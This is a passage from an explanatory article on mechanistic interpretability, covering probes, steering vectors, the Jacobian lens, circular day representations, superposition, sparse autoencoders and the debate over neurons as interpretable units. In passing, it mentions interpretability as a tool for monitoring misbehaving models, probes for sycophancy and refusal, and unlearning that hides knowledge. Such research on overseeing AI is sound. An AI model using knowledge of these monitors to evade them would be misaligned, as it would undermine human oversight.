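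- The model itself uses the direction when it produces its ordinary outputs.

### A probe in two dimensions

To train a probe, an engineer runs the model on labelled texts, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits a regression that predicts the label. The model's own weights do not change. The engineer then tests the probe on texts not used to fit it.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. French text adds (1, 0) to the activation and each degree of formality adds (1, 1):

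| Text | Activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| English, informal | (0, 0) | 0 |
| English, formal | (1, 1) | 0 |
| French, informal | (1, 0) | 1 |
| French, formal | (2, 1) | 1 |

The first neuron alone can't identify French, because its value is 1 for both formal English and informal French. A regression finds the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of formality and fit all four labels. These weights also work on very formal texts that were not in the table, giving 0 for English at (2, 2) and 1 for French at (3, 2).

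The probe's weights are not the direction that French adds. Subtracting the average English activation from the average French one gives (1, 0), the correct direction. Adding the probe's weights instead would change the activation by

(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

which makes the text doubly French and less formal. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the two kinds of vector also respond differently to a change of units. If the second neuron's values doubled, the formality direction would become (1, 2), while the probe's second weight would shrink to −0.5.

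A probe's result also depends on how the experimenter describes the concept. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true. This rule is XOR with the answers reversed, so no weighted sum of those two facts can compute it.

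### Did the probe or the model do the work?

A straight line can separate the four activations in the table for 14 of the 16 ways to label them, so we learn almost nothing from a perfect fit. Real activations have thousands of entries, and a probe with enough weights may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the model has computed.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. If the real task is to read each word's part of speech, the control task assigns each word an arbitrary tag that stays the same in every sentence. Nothing in training would lead the model to compute these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary tags has a selectivity of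 only 5 points. One that scores 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33 points, so it is much better evidence about the model despite being less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than nonlinear ones, which is a reason to prefer them.

A related check is to shuffle the labels. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which embeddings lined up with attributes such as age and occupation better than they did when the researchers paired the two at random. The earlier test, which uses the probe on a network with random weights, instead checks whether training put the information there.

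A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something that the model doesn't use. In the two-neuron example, if every later layer uses only the second neuron, the probe can still detect French perfectly, but that information has no effect on the output.

### Probes that carry over to a new task

Probes are more convincing when they work on a task they were not trained on. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained linear probes only on plain sums such as "6+8=". For a period T, one pair of probes predicts the cosine and sine of 2π × sum / T, which give the sum's position on a circle that wraps around every T numbers. With T = 10, 4 and 14 share a position, so the pair identifies the sum's last digit. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

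Probes trained on addition also detected circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the model's layer 18 activity on questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model apparently computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers.

To check that the model uses this sum, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activation that carries it from a question about months into an unrelated addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied activation still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of these errors seem to arise when the model converts the sum back to a month.

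### Steering with a direction

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B twelve unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. They took the difference between activations for late and early times of day, removed the part that also distinguishes weekdays, and added the rest to the activations at the word "Wednesday". Steering towards "early" made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and steering towards "late" made it 1.1 hours later. A random vector of the same length changed it by less than 0.03 hours, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

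A steering effect doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose a later neuron in the French example computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 5). It is off for every text mentioned above, so it doesn't affect how the model handles them. Adding 10 × (1, 0) to the activation for any of these texts turns on this neuron, which no real text activates, and may change the output. Feucht and colleagues could also steer answers with their probes' directions, but had to make the features ten times their usual size. Their experiment of copying an activation from a real question is better evidence of use, because the model had produced the copied values itself.

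Steering can also be unreliable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can drift between layers or languages, their effect can level off as the vector gets longer, and they are rarely exactly at right angles to one another, so changing one concept can disturb another.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe needs labels for a concept chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary without labels or a preselected concept. It does this by measuring how activations affect the model's later output.

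A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, it records how much each number in the final layer's activation would change if a number in an earlier layer's activation increased slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged these matrices over a thousand prompts, and over effects on the same token position and all later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final steps: normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

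Golden's matrices, described earlier, exactly reproduce a model's output for a single text. The Jacobian lens uses the same matrix at each layer for every text, so it is not exact. Averaging can also hide an effect. In the XOR network, the slope for x₁ is +1 for some inputs and −1 for others. If there are equal numbers of each, the average slope is zero, even though x₁ affects the output for every input.

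An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It gives similar results in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens is most useful for revealing intermediate steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations, leaving everything at right angles to both unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such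 swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In a related test, the researchers made a probe-like vector for each unstated concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a part built from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. So the largest part of a probe's vector isn't necessarily the part that most affects the answer.

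Whether the model uses a direction can also depend on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to answer questions about the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average. Their method sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also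 changes how the slopes are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably.

The J++ lens is still linear, because a weighted sum of matrices is a matrix:

(a₁J₁ + a₂J₂ + …)h = a₁J₁h + a₂J₂h + …

The weights stay the same for every activation. A lens that used a different matrix for each cluster of activations would be piecewise linear, like a ReLU network.

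### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months too. If the days have numbers d from 0 to 6, day d lies near

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Each day still has its own direction, and a straight line can separate it from the other six. A single rotation moves every day to the next, but adding a single vector cannot. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps around the week add up to zero.

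To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about as many as guessing would get.

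Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not add days by rotating around the weekday circle. The circle is present where the model processes the name of the day, but the model combines the inputs at the end of the prompt in layer 18, and no weekday circle appears there until layers 22 to 25. The two results are compatible, because the model can use the circle to identify the starting day even if it adds in base 10.

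### Curves or separate points?

Since 2024, researchers have reported other curved structures. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, describes the geometry that a model uses to count the characters in a line of text. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curved surface for colours and, in a model trained on genomes, the tree of life.

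Curves matter for steering because a straight path from Monday to Friday passes close to the centre of the circle, at a distance of 0.22 of the radius, where there is no day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead steered along a curve through the days and found that distances along it matched distances between the model's output probabilities.

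Researchers have tested whether a model uses the points between two days on the circle to represent the time between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" is shifted slightly from Monday towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues later found such shifts too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway along the circle to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

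When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. They attribute Wurgaft's smooth results to steering at layer 28, where little computation remains before the output. Their evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to a continuous concept such as colour.

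### Whether the exceptions refute the hypothesis

The circles show that not every feature is a single direction, but features could still add and scale. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a small flat subspace. In response to their work, Anthropic revised its definition of a feature to allow several dimensions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the curved picture as a generalisation of the hypothesis.

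The enlarged hypothesis risks becoming too easy to satisfy, since any set of activations lies in some flat subspace. Its substance comes from its rules about adding and scaling, which researchers can test. Gupta and colleagues did so, perhaps unintentionally, with sentences that expressed varying degrees of certainty about the day. As the certainty decreased, the activation moved inwards along one day's direction, not around the circle towards the other day. For pairs of days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the radius. The weaker concept had a shorter vector, as the hypothesis predicts.

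The scaling rule has one known exception. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, stores tokens in concentric layers. In that network, a vector's length indicates a token's position in the sequence, not the strength of a concept. This shows that training doesn't always produce linear structure, so researchers need to explain why it is common in language models.

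### Why training might produce linear structure

One proposed reason is that linear structure takes little computation to use. Every layer of a transformer takes weighted sums of the residual stream, so a single neuron can respond to a concept that has its own direction, whereas a concept encoded like an XOR of two features needs an extra layer to extract. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative.

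For the last layer there is a mathematical argument. The score of each possible next token is h · u, where h is the final activation and u is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. After softmax, this gives

ln(probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = h · (u_queen − u_king)

If changing "He is the" to "She is the" should multiply the odds of "queen" over "king" by a thousand, this product must rise by 6.9, whatever else the text contains. Training the model to predict such odds therefore pushes it to represent the distinction along a fixed direction. Theorists have extended this argument to prove that softmax and the usual loss promote linear structure, but their proofs cover only the final layer.

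The training data also seem to affect which relations a linear map can capture. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear map could turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but could not do the same for a company and its chief executive. The maps worked for relations whose words often occur together in the training text. This is a correlation, and other factors may also matter. Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that correlations between words can also produce circles in a model's activity.

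None of these accounts explains why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the proofs don't apply. In a 28-layer model, for instance, probes and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

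## Neurons and learned features as units of explanation

A probe finds the direction of one concept that an engineer has chosen in advance. Explaining a whole model requires a list of all its directions. The neurons are the obvious list, since each one adds a multiple of a single fixed vector to the residual stream. After 2020, many researchers stopped using neurons and began training second networks to produce a better list, but some of them returned to neurons in late 2026.

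### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in the 2014 image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When it is active, an engineer can't tell which of the two activated it, and a large weight from it to the next layer could be there because of either one. Anthropic studied a small language model in 2023 and concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because so many neurons are polysemantic.

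The usual explanation was superposition, the overlap of directions in a network with more features than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and the network needs to represent cats, cars and clocks. It can point the three features 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

clock = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read one of them, the next layer uses that feature's direction as the weights of a sum and applies ReLU.

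| In the picture | Activation | Cat reading | Car reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the sums for the other two are −0.5, ReLU sets them to zero, and the readings are exact. When two features are present, each one's reading is halved, and when all three are present, every reading is zero.

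The arrangement therefore pays only if the features are rare. If each one is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error over the three readings is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give cats and cars a neuron each and always guess the average for clocks, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). When each feature appears in 5% of pictures, this error is 0.048, twelve times superposition's error of 0.004. When each feature appears in half of the pictures, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25.

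Both neurons in this layer are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second is positive for cars and negative for clocks. Small trained networks also behave this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one built by Anthropic that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. Such experiments show that superposition can happen, but their networks are designed to have too few neurons, so they don't establish whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in ordinary networks.

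### Sparse autoencoders

If the features really do overlap, looking at neurons one at a time won't reveal them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the directions from a large collection of the model's activations. It is a network with one hidden layer, and its task is to reproduce its own input. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d f + b

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The vector f has many more entries than h, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given input by minimising

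|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

*Methodological disaster zone*, an essay by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, describes the columns of the decoder matrix W_d as a dictionary of features, with f determining which are active and how strongly. The columns normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. The decoder computes the weighted sum described by the linear representation hypothesis, using directions learned by the SAE rather than found by a person.

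For the cats, cars and clocks, an SAE with the three directions as its decoder columns and encoder rows, and no constants, would output exactly the readings in the table. The penalty would then distort them slightly. If a cat is present with strength 1, the loss for an output of f₁ is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE outputs 0.9. Later designs avoid this by keeping a set number of the largest entries and discarding the rest, but engineers still have to choose that number and the length of the list.

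In 2023, Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One of them became active for the Golden Gate Bridge. A reader summarizing the work under the post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* noted that the features work across languages and across text and images, and that the bridge feature lies close to those for other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers turned the bridge feature up far beyond its normal range, Claude described itself as the bridge.

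SAEs also seemed to solve the original problem in InceptionV1, the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors missing from the set of neurons earlier researchers had identified, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

### What the reconstructions leave out

An SAE's output only approximates the activation, so researchers can test an SAE by replacing the activation with its output and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

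That sounds much worse than the figures in most SAE papers, although both can describe the same result. As models get better, further reductions in loss become very expensive. For a model with a loss of 2.0, a typical curve relating loss to training compute is roughly

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × (share of the original compute)^(−0.15)

A tenth of the compute gives a loss of 2.12 and a hundredth gives 2.30. Many papers instead reported "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with deleting the layer's activations. If deletion raises the loss from 2 to 10 and the SAE raises it to 2.30, the SAE has recovered 7.7 of the 8 points, or 96%. Leo Gao, who had trained large SAEs at OpenAI, replied to Bushnaq that this measure gives misleadingly high numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the concern but pointed out that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

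A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs a model's activations badly may still have found some of the model's real features, perhaps half of them, and missed the others. But anyone who uses it to explain a behaviour has to assume that the behaviour doesn't depend on the features it missed.

A list of readable SAE features is also weak evidence about what a model has learned. In 2025, researchers trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random and found that the features were often readable. Common summary scores, including automated ratings of how easy the features are to explain, differed little between trained and random transformers. Some features of the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but researchers couldn't tell from the average scores whether a given SAE had found any. Random transformers may yield readable features because text itself consists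 of many sparse, overlapping properties, which a random network passes on, as the random copies of BERT did with film reviews. Another possibility is that random layers create or amplify such structure.

SAEs also did poorly on a practical task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on SAE features. Goodfire staff discussed the same problem on the Latent Space podcast, for tasks that included detecting hallucinations and personal data.

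This comparison favours the probe, which has labels for exactly the concept it must detect, whereas an SAE must represent everything in the activation. It also doesn't test the SAE's main attraction, which is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Still, the comparison influenced researchers' priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes that change mainly to the growing need to investigate and monitor misbehaving models, so it doesn't imply that the team considers decomposing a network impossible.

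### The cat-and-car neuron again

Meanwhile, other researchers had started to doubt the common view that neurons are poor units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a behaviour through MLP neurons requires no more components than tracing it through SAE features. If so, the extra approximation an SAE introduces brings little benefit for tracing behaviours.

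In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped find the cat-and-car neuron and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In his new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report on the essay.

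If this reading is right, a V on a plain background should activate the neuron, and a car photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. Such tests are needed because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two objects.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature in one layer of InceptionV1 seems to spread into several dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. In the example of cats, cars and clocks above, the recovery step is the weighted sum that turns (−0.5, 0.87) back into a value of 1 for the car. Cammarata now says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure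 this explanation requires.

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made architectural changes of a kind that helps deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated features the most. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence that superposition was not the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret. The result may not apply to language models, because they have to represent far more, and much rarer, things than an image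 classifier, and superposition is useful when features are rare.

### What "one main job" means

Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Older surveys found neurons much harder to explain. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for how well a rater could explain it, and that OpenAI's automated project of the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

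The word "pole" matters for reading the 90%. In most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is

Swish(g) × u

With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7, and with u = −2 it is −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides separately, so a neuron that responds to tax law on one side and football on the other counts as two clean poles. This makes sense if the network uses the two sides as different signals, but it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single function.

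The result also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs, while someone who had followed its training could count one. Weak activations raise the same problem, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines.

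Cammarata acknowledges all this, warns against relying too heavily on the score, and thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron. For strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%. The survey makes it hard to argue that most neurons are random jumbles, but it cannot establish a precise percentage or show how much of the model's behaviour the main jobs account for.

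### Silencing the weak activations

In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

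At any moment, most of these neurons contribute little. This matters for interpretation because a neuron is usually easiest to describe when it is strongly active. In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret with a new activation function, and *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes the company's suspicion that superposition had returned through the smaller activations. In the Qwen model, at least, the smaller activations don't account for most of the effect on the loss.

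A 2.9% rise isn't negligible, however. On the curve used for SAEs above, it takes the loss from 2.0 to 2.06, the loss expected of a model trained with about 30% of the original compute. Tigges and colleagues changed every layer, yet did much less damage than Bushnaq reported for a single SAE in 2024. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the silencing left attention untouched.

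A description of a model can also reproduce most of its performance without explaining how it works. *Dmitry's Koan* points out that a table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three words accounts for almost all of the difference in loss between a random network and a large Llama model, yet such a table would not explain Llama. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so rare events barely change it. If silencing weak activations ruined the prediction of one token in 100,000, adding 5 to the loss there, the average would rise by 0.00005.

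People want to understand models in large part because of rare events. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replied to Goodfire that interpretability was supposed to help explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* had already made a similar complaint about the whole field, arguing that risks often arise in the edge cases that a general explanation overlooks.

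### Testing a written description

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later ones used its output, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The method can put two texts that look very different into the same mode if the network processes them alike, which is better than asking a person whether they seem related. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

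AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways. In the simplest test, another model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. That comparison is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the model misjudges 5% of each kind. It will find 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag nearly 5,000 others.

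A harder test checked whether the description could replace the neuron. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. On passages where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses removed 73% of the increase in loss that the best possible substitute could remove. For example, if switching off the neuron added 0.10 to the loss and the best substitute could remove 0.08 of that, the guesses would remove about 0.06. This is better evidence than the detection score because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. The test replaced one neuron at a time, and the errors might build up if someone replaced thousands.

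The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the description only summarised the neuron's known examples. The result shows that the description captures what strongly activates the neuron, although the neuron may do other things at lower activation levels that this text doesn't test.

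### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers had usually interpreted a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, instead uses the Jacobian lens to translate the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream into words.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to John the Evangelist. In both cases the neuron adds "John", though by the usual standard it looks highly polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

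In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that a given output means roughly the same thing in most layers, contrary to an old worry that each layer has its own code. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

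The 1% is consistent with the finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The two Johns have only the word "John" in common, so later layers must use other information to tell them apart. A neuron's output can therefore be readable even when its role in a particular sentence is not. This measurement also has the limits of the Jacobian lens, such as noisy output in early layers.

Readable neurons are moderately useful. In Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons picked by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This resembles the SAE result, except that finding the neurons required no training. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. They also helped show that most of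 the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge, seem to hide it instead.

### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and every neuron is available for every token.

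| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons they need falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" by share but not by number. The share is a fair measure of how selective the neurons are, but the number is more relevant to explaining a prediction. The largest model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, far more than a person can read.

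Explaining one particular behaviour is easier than this number suggests, because far fewer neurons affect it. A model predicting the word after "The capital of France is" also keeps track of grammar, tone and much else that will matter later in the text. Arora's traces include only the neurons that affect the behaviour being explained.

The same study casts some doubt on how typical the Goodfire model is. Besides routed experts, the model's MLP layers include a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left alone. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

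The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends all the tokens about cooking to one expert, the neurons in that expert may receive no other tokens to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the explanation may not apply there. None of these measurements tests Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a model can need many neurons that are each easy to describe.

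### How much of a model this explains

Cammarata's essay attracted far more attention than interpretability research usually does. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the essay while the company was discussing partnering with Goodfire or buying it.

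Others in the field were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, though Potts had written the year before, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), that interpretability's successes were multiplying fast. "Hunch" is a fair word for parts of the October essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, but it fits the experiments published in November less well. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture.

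Jacob Hilton gave the harshest estimate, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Hilton is vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center. *Returning to ARC* describes the center's aim as explaining a network's behaviour well enough to detect misalignment. A label such as "Colorado" falls far short of that standard. Hilton's figure is a judgement, because there is no agreed unit for measuring a model's inner workings.

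Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because describing a network's parts does not explain how they work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.33 million neurons. Describing each in twenty words would take about 27 million words and still leave out the connections, and there are nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

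Output weights can matter even with two neurons. In the XOR network, the first neuron is active when at least one input is 1, and the second when both are. The output is the first activation minus twice the second. When both inputs are 1, the activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 0. If the second neuron's output weight were −1 instead of −2, that output would be 1 and the network would compute OR, although both neuron descriptions would still be correct.

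## Tracing a computation from input to output

Researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that work together to carry out an identifiable computation. They usually check a proposed circuit by ablation, switching off a part to see what changes. Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely this way, but for large language models they have so far produced only partial accounts of single predictions.

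### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero once they reach a limit, like the hours on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. They then worked out from the trained weights how the network gets its answers.

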